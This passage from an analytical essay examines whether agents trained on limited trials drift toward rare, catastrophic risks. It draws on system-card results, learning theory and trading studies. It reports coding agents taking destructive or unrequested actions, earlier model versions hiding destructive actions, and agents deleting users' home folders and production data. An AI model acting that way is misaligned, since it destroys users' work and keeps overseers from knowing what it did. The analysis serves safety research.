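| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 |

The score for GPT-5.3-Codex comes from OwnYourAI's copy of OpenAI's table, and the last two scores come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

Failures fell by about two-thirds up to GPT-5.3-Codex. This counts against drift, though OpenAI was training its models to avoid the behaviour it was measuring. GPT-5.6 Sol then failed 17% of the time, up from 12% for GPT-5.5, an apparent step back toward recklessness.

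A change in prompting may explain the decline. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the company had added instructions for the model to clarify conflicting edits with the user before continuing. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI stopped relying on extra cautious prompting because it wanted the models to act more independently. If GPT-5.2-Codex also had no such instructions, the fairest comparison for GPT-5.6 Sol is with that model, and the score rose from 0.76 to 0.83. This assumes that the test stayed the same, which is uncertain because OpenAI revises its evaluations.

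OpenAI also found that GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5, for example by taking actions nobody had asked for, though it describes the absolute rates as low. This is the best sign of rising exposure among the coding agents, but it doesn't identify the cause. The two models differ in many ways, and the greater independence was partly intended, as was the greater assertiveness of Waymo's cars.

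Anthropic's models have mostly become safer. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives failure rates on a test of destructive actions in production systems, the live systems a business depends on. Claude Opus 4.5 failed 25.0% of the time, Opus 4.6 8.2% and Mythos Preview 0.8%.

The same summary also reports a behavioural audit of different versions of one model, Mythos Preview. The audit found several cases in which earlier versions took destructive actions without disclosing them, and none in the final version. This comparison is closer to what the *direction* condition requires than one between different products, and it shows exposure falling. But the change reflects all of Anthropic's later training, including any work to prevent such actions. Training that rewarded only finished tasks might have had the opposite effect.

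In another test, Anthropic took coding sessions that contained a destructive action and had a model continue from an earlier point. Opus 4.6 took a destructive action at least 40% of the time and Mythos Preview at most 25% of the time, according to *Claude Code*, another summary of the card. Anthropic used sessions from both models, because using only those in which Opus 4.6 had gone wrong would have made Opus look worse than it was. Mythos Preview was less destructive in both sets. Anthropic later reported another substantial reduction in reckless and destructive actions in Opus 4.8.

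### The deleted home folders

These tests measure fairly common failures in situations designed to provoke them, but the incidents users fear most are much rarer. People had complained about Codex deleting their files since at least autumn 2025, and several serious cases became public in July 2026, soon after the release of GPT-5.6.

In one incident, an agent cleared the tables of a production database and then said it "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests", according to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*. In another, the investor Matt Shumer asked for a cleanup and lost almost all the files on a Mac. A second agent that was supposed to review the work ran the command that deleted the home folder, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*.

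Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI investigated a handful of such reports and described the most common cause in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces. The model tried to point $HOME, the variable that stores the location of the user's home folder, to a temporary folder, and then deleted the real home folder by mistake. This usually happened when users had given the agent full access and turned off the sandbox, which normally stops an agent from changing files outside the project.

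This is a clear case of *exposure*. The Decoder reports that OpenAI calls the deletions extremely rare, but a single one can destroy years of work. They could easily have escaped testing. By the surgeons' rule, showing that a model deletes a home folder in fewer than one in a million sessions would take about three million sessions without a deletion. A test of whether a model preserves a user's edits might also miss a mistake with a variable, much as rerunning old falls missed one humanoid robot's remaining weaknesses.

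*Concealment* is plausible too. If the models were trained on disposable machines, deleting the home folder there may have brought little or no penalty. But human programmers also change $HOME, so a model could have learned the technique from text before any reinforcement learning.

The number of reports doesn't show whether agents have become more or less likely to destroy a user's home folder, because it also depends on how many people use the agents, how much access they allow and how much publicity earlier cases received. A better test would give saved versions of one model the same cleanup tasks and level of access on a disposable machine with a realistic home folder, and count the commands that would destroy the folder. Users who turn off the sandbox knowingly accept some risk, but they don't choose how often the model makes this mistake.

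## The case that the drift is mostly theory

The ant that learned to run too fast is the clearest example of drift so far, and the researchers planted the hazard themselves. Many others have trained agents on limited trials. If such training favours hidden tail exposure, a sceptic can fairly ask why clear, unplanned cases are so hard to find.

No researcher seems to have published this objection as a complete argument, so the version here is an inference from the literature:

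1. If optimization on limited trials pulls agents toward hidden tail exposure, drift should appear wherever developers train agents that way.
2. Researchers have studied many such agents.
3. Clear, unplanned cases of drift are scarce.
4. The effect is therefore weak, rare or offset by something else in training.

The third premise is hard to dispute. The hedging agents that speculated were mostly following a badly chosen objective, and the humanoid robot's falls became rarer as it trained. The argument is weaker in two other places. Theory may not predict drift everywhere, and the conclusion assumes that researchers would have noticed any drift.

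### An argument that drift should be common

Beale, Battey and colleagues (2019), in *An Unethical Optimization Principle*, come closest to defending the opposite view. They imagine an AI choosing from a large set of business strategies. A few of these would later bring a penalty, such as a fine or a boycott, that the AI's estimates leave out. For each strategy,

apparent return = true return + hidden penalty + estimation error.

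If strategies with and without delayed penalties have equal average returns once the penalties arrive, the ones with penalties look better beforehand by the size of the penalty. An optimizer that picks the highest apparent return will therefore choose them more often than chance.

If 5% of strategies carry a hidden penalty and optimizing multiplies the odds of picking one by 10, the chance of picking one rises from 5% to about 35%. As the set of strategies grows, that chance approaches certainty if returns follow a bell curve but levels off if they have fat tails. In one fat-tailed example, the odds rise only 1.4-fold if the penalized strategies' returns are 5% more spread out than the others', but 17-fold if they are 50% more spread out.

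This is a mathematical argument, and Beale and colleagues tested no trained agents. The argument also depends on hidden dangers bringing visible benefits. That is reasonable for selling options, because the buyer pays the seller to take the risk, but doubtful for the humanoid, which gains nothing from being prone to fall.

The sceptic's first premise is too broad. We should expect drift only where a dangerous policy earns more than a safe one whenever the disaster doesn't happen. Many of the agents studied probably had no such policy available, so we learn little from finding no drift in them.

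### How much a clean record can show

Even where drift is possible, a study has to be large enough to detect it. In the same-day options task, Luo and colleagues tested eight models on 102 episodes each, or 816 in total. The table shows how often a test of 102 or 816 episodes would miss a rare loss if every episode were independent.

| Chance of the loss per episode | Missed in 102 episodes | Missed in 816 episodes |
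|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 36% | 0.03% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 44% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 92% |

The last column is too optimistic because all eight models traded on the same days. If only a market crash can trigger the loss, adding models doesn't add crashes, so the middle column is the better guide. Luo and colleagues chose 2025 partly because it was turbulent, which improves the odds of seeing a shock, but it is still one year.

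Zhang (2026), in *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs*, audited 91 papers on trading with language models, of which 75 included a trading test. The median test lasted 12 months, and a quarter lasted six months or less. If a severe crash has a 10% chance of happening in any year, a one-year test misses it 90% of the time. Seventy-five one-year tests would almost certainly include a crash if they covered separate, independent years, but if they all covered the same year, they would miss it as often as a single test.

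Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found much the same in a smaller review, *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*. Of ten eligible papers that used real market prices, eight had no test that ran for a continuous year. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (2025) recommends at least three years of data for daily trading, but even a three-year test would miss the crash in this example 73% of the time.

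Repeating an experiment doesn't fix this. Zhang's audit found 23 papers that reported a number of trials without correcting their results for it, and in 13 of them the trials were just reruns of one configuration with different random seeds. Reruns can also be less varied than they look. In *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026), three of five runs with the same language model produced nearly identical best strategies.

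Selective publication removes more of the evidence. Suppose 20 teams each develop an agent with policy A's odds, test it on 50 trials and publish only if it makes money. About 12 of the agents will have no losses. The other eight will lose money, so readers will see only the 12 records without a loss. Only 17 of the 75 papers in Zhang's audit disclosed how many strategies the researchers had tried or corrected the results for that search.

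The trading agent FinMem shows how this kind of selection can affect an agent's attitude to risk. According to Xu and colleagues, its developers chose the risk setting that earned the most in testing. That procedure would favour a setting with a hidden tail if the test period was calm. *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that FinMem's 23% gain on Microsoft shares became a 22% loss in a slightly different period with trading costs included, but nobody has shown that a hidden tail was responsible.

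Many studies also report only averages and standard deviations, which don't distinguish a rare loss from a rare gain. Testing for drift requires comparing the tails of earlier and later versions of the same agent, and very few studies do this.

Suppose someone thinks drift is equally likely to be common or to hardly ever happen. If a study would detect common drift 95% of the time and finds none, the probability that drift is common should fall from 50% to about 5%. If the study would detect it only 20% of the time, the probability should fall only to 44%. Most of the published record is probably closer to the 20% case.

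### Making the claim testable

Sceptics can reasonably reply that even if every clean record is compatible with a hidden tail, a clean record isn't evidence for one. Someone who answers every negative result by proposing a rarer disaster is no longer making a testable claim.

The claim is easier to test when there is a limit to what the agent can lose. Suppose a trading agent can't borrow or sell options, so the most it can lose is its whole account. Its strategy earns 0.1% more per day than a safe alternative. A total loss would cancel this advantage only if it happened more than about once in 1,000 days, ignoring the profits that a ruined account can no longer earn. By the surgeons' rule, 3,000 days without a total loss, or about 12 years of trading, would be enough to rule that out, provided the days were independent and typical of the future. Without a limit on losses, no record is long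 enough, because a loss too rare to appear in it could still be large enough to cancel the advantage.

Researchers can also look for warning signs instead of waiting for the disaster. Examining whether an agent's options gain or lose value over time is one way, and searching for the starting positions that make a robot fall is another. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, study a third, which Jones and co-authors introduced in 2025:

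1. Give the model many ordinary test inputs and score how close it comes to failing on each.
2. Plot the highest scores against how rare they are and fit a straight line.
3. Extend the line to estimate the worst score among the far larger number of inputs the model will meet in use.

Schwarzer and Niekum give the example of a failure that occurs on one prompt in 100 million. A test of a million prompts would miss it 99% of the time, but it would occur about 100 times in ten billion prompts of actual use.

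The forecast can still be too optimistic if the test lacks the kinds of input that cause the worst failures. When Schwarzer and Niekum tried it on real user prompts marked as toxic, it underestimated the highest risk for all 11 language models they tested. They then trained models to make the forecast more accurate, which cut an agent's squared forecast error by a factor of 14 in a simulated grid with rare traps.

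Researchers could test for drift with little effort by applying the same forecast to versions of an agent saved during training. If the predicted worst case got steadily worse, sceptics would have a specific result to explain, and if it improved, those who believe in drift would have to explain why the forecast was wrong.

### The hot stove effect

The sceptic can also argue that learning from experience makes agents *more* cautious. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, hot or cold. A learner that has a bad experience with an option stops trying it, so it never finds out whether the experience was just bad luck. A learner that has a lucky experience keeps trying the option and soon finds out how good it really is, which means that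 only overestimates get corrected.

In one hypothetical case, 1,000 learners can take a sure 0 or a fair gamble that wins or loses 1. Each learner starts with the gamble and permanently gives it up once its average result falls below zero. In a second case, another 1,000 learners start with policy A, which earns 1 but has a 1% chance of losing 150. They know that policy B always earns 0.5, and they switch to it once A's average result falls below 0.5.

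| Rounds played | Still taking the fair gamble | Still using policy A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 990 |
| 10 | 246 | 904 |
| 50 | 112 | 605 |
| 100 | 80 | 366 |
| 300 | 46 | 49 |

The fair gamble breaks even on average, but more than nine in ten learners have abandoned it by round 100. Most learners are still using Policy A at round 50, although it is a very bad choice. By round 300, nearly all of them have taken losses from it and stopped using it.

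If A's loss were a hundred times rarer and a hundred times larger, about 970 of the 1,000 learners would still be using A at round 300, because the hot stove effect protects a learner only after the loss has occurred.

The bias can appear even when learners don't give up an option entirely. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives an example in which a learner tries an option twice. The payoffs follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If those two payoffs average above zero, the learner tries the option ten more times, and otherwise only once more. A first average of +1 shrinks to 2/12 ≈ 0.17 on average, because ten new payoffs dilute it. A first average of −1 shrinks only to −2/3 on average, because there is just one new payoff. Across all learners, the final average is −0.141 instead of 0, and 58.7% end up with a negative estimate.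 The bias fades as the learner collects more data.

Some standard algorithms learn to avoid risk even though nobody designed them to. In *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, Haupt and Narayanan (2022) analysed ε-greedy, a simple method that usually takes the action with the best average so far and occasionally takes one at random. Given a choice between a sure 0 and a gamble that wins or loses 1, it eventually takes the sure option almost every time. In simulations, it could favour the safe action for a long time even when the risky one was better on average.

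Small changes to the algorithm can remove or reverse the bias. Giving extra credit to actions that the algorithm has rarely tried makes it neutral toward risk. So does giving more weight to payoffs from actions it was unlikely to choose, at least when there are two equally good actions and enough exploration. A stronger version of that weighting, which completely removes the statistical bias from the estimates, makes the algorithm risk-seeking. Haupt and Narayanan didn't test a gamble with a rare, severe loss.

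A little evidence also comes from neural networks. *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained five agents, each with a different attitude to risk, to choose between a certain and a risky payoff. The agent that should have been risk-neutral came out slightly risk-averse, and the researchers suspect that random exploration during training was the cause.

Language-model agents can show a similar pattern when they write themselves notes about past tasks. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave 11 models a log showing that one of two tools was clearly more reliable. The models then wrote a lesson from a run in which the better tool had failed by chance. With that lesson in memory, they picked the worse tool for the next run 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% with an irrelevant note. Lucky successes with the worse tool had no comparable effect. Five of the models,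 including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, showed little or no such effect from the unlucky failures.

This resembles the hot stove effect, but Nakayashiki tested only one choice after each lesson. An agent that kept using tools might correct itself or might avoid the better tool indefinitely. The failures were also minor and temporary, so the experiment can't show how an agent would treat a disaster it had never seen.

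### Why small samples hide rare losses

Psychologists have found a bias in the other direction. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues offered students a choice between losing 3 for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble is slightly worse, with an average loss of 3.2. It was chosen by 36% of students when they could read the odds, and by 72% when they had to learn the odds by clicking buttons that showed sample outcomes.

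The students typically drew only about 15 samples, split between the two options. Of the 25 who learned by clicking, 12 saw the loss of 32 less often than expected from its true odds. All 12 took the gamble, compared with six of the other 13.

Small samples tend to understate rare events even when the sampling is fair. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from an option with a 10% chance of a loss, they should see two losses each on average. About 392 will see one or none, 285 exactly two and 323 more than two. More people will therefore underestimate the chance of a loss than overestimate it, even though the average across the group is accurate.

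Psychologists disagree about whether sampling error explains the whole gap between how people choose when they read the odds and how they choose when they learn them from experience. Some think it does, but Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that people underweight rare events even beyond sampling error. This matters for machines because sampling error affects any learner that relies on a few outcomes, including a neural network, while a quirk of human memory or attention may not carry over.

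### When each effect wins

The students in Hertwig and colleagues' study could sample without consequences, so a bad draw gave them no reason to stop sampling. The hot stove effect requires a learner that stops getting information about an option once it stops choosing that option.

Denrell's *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* (2007) brings the two effects into one theory. If a gamble's gains and losses are symmetric, a learner that avoids options with poor results will come to prefer a sure payoff equal to the gamble's average. If the gamble usually pays a little and occasionally loses a lot, the same learner can become risk-seeking. Learning what the rejected option would have paid also increases risk-taking, because a learner that abandoned the gamble after a loss can see it pay off again and return to it.

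This may help explain why the language models that Horowitz and Plonsky tested kept taking a gamble with a rare loss of 10. The models saw the payoffs of both options after every round, so avoiding the gamble didn't stop them from learning about it. Deep hedging agents similarly train on simulated price paths, which show what every possible trade would have earned, so the hot stove effect is unlikely to protect them.

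It should be strongest for agents that learn only from their own actions and experience the loss many times before training ends. Most robots and driving agents learn only from their own actions, but that isn't enough. The ant experienced the damage repeatedly and still sped up. One likely reason is that, unlike the learners in the table, an algorithm that learns from one batch at a time keeps no running average of past losses.

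### Safeguards in training and what deployment lacks

Some common training practices may also suppress drift, which would fit the sceptic's claim that something offsets it. The most effective is probably letting the agent fail early in training, which takes developers no extra work. An untrained driving agent or walking robot crashes or falls thousands of times, so it learns how bad these failures are long before it is skilled enough for them to become rare.

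This works only if clumsiness causes the disaster. A market crash is no more likely when an untrained agent is trading, and a network link doesn't break because the design is new. We should therefore expect more drift in trading, insurance and infrastructure than in driving or walking. The ant fits this explanation, because its early versions were too slow to risk damage and so had no early failures to learn from.

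Heavy penalties for crashing help less than one might expect. Raising policy A's loss from 150 to 1,500 does not change the results of the 61% of 50-trial tests that contain no loss.

Clipping, which limits the size of a reward or penalty, may make matters worse. Developers use it because extreme values can disrupt learning. *Exploiting Distributional Temporal Difference Learning to Deal with Tail Risk* (Bossaerts, Huang and Yadav, 2020) showed this disruption in simulations where extreme gains and losses were common. Standard agents kept switching which action they rated best, even after a lot of training, but they did not drift toward risk or away from it. The paper's remedy gives extreme outcomes less weight, which is harmless when large gains and losses balance out.

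Clipping can be disastrous when a policy has a rare, large loss and no matching gain. If policy A gains 1 in 99% of cases and loses 150 in the rest, clipping the loss to 1 raises A's average to 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, above B's 0.5. Any limit below 49 makes A look better than B. More data doesn't correct this, because the objective leaves out the full size of the loss even if the agent meets it thousands of times.

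The more helpful safeguards mostly disappear once an agent is in use. Developers can't crash a real car thousands of times to teach an agent caution, and an agent that continues to learn from its own work will see very few disasters. Users may also keep the agents with the best recent results and replace the rest, which repeats the selection that favours policy A. Both are reasons to doubt that the lack of drift in simulators would carry over to agents that keep adapting in the world.

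### Fund managers as evidence

People who believe in drift often point to fund managers, some of whom collect small profits until a crash ruins them. But managers can have a reason to do this that is unrelated to limited trials. Suppose a manager keeps 20% of any gain and pays nothing toward losses. Policy A earns the manager 0.2 × 0.99 ≈ 0.20 per trial and policy B earns 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, so a selfish manager who knows the odds perfectly will choose A.

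An agent collects no fees, so this part of the human evidence doesn't transfer directly. But a developer can accidentally create the same incentive by clipping losses, or by ending an episode at bankruptcy without penalizing the agent for any remaining debt.

Managers can also read about crashes that happened before their careers began. A reinforcement learning agent learns only from its trials, which makes it more vulnerable than a human. But language models are trained on accounts of the crashes that managers read about, and a simulator can expose an agent to more crashes than any human could experience. It is therefore hard to say in general whether agents should be more or less prone to this mistake than people.

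Markets eventually remove some reckless managers as well. In *Experiential Learning, Competitive Selection, and Downside Risk*, Jaspersen and Peter (2017) used simulations to compare how learning and competition change a population of decision-makers. Learning from experience made them slightly more willing, in the long run, to accept risks skewed toward large losses, but competition, in which successful decision-makers replaced unsuccessful ones, made the population strongly averse to such risks.

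This supports the sceptic only if selection continues long enough for the disasters to happen. A developer who compares ten versions of an agent on the same quiet year is choosing among them before any has had a chance to fail.
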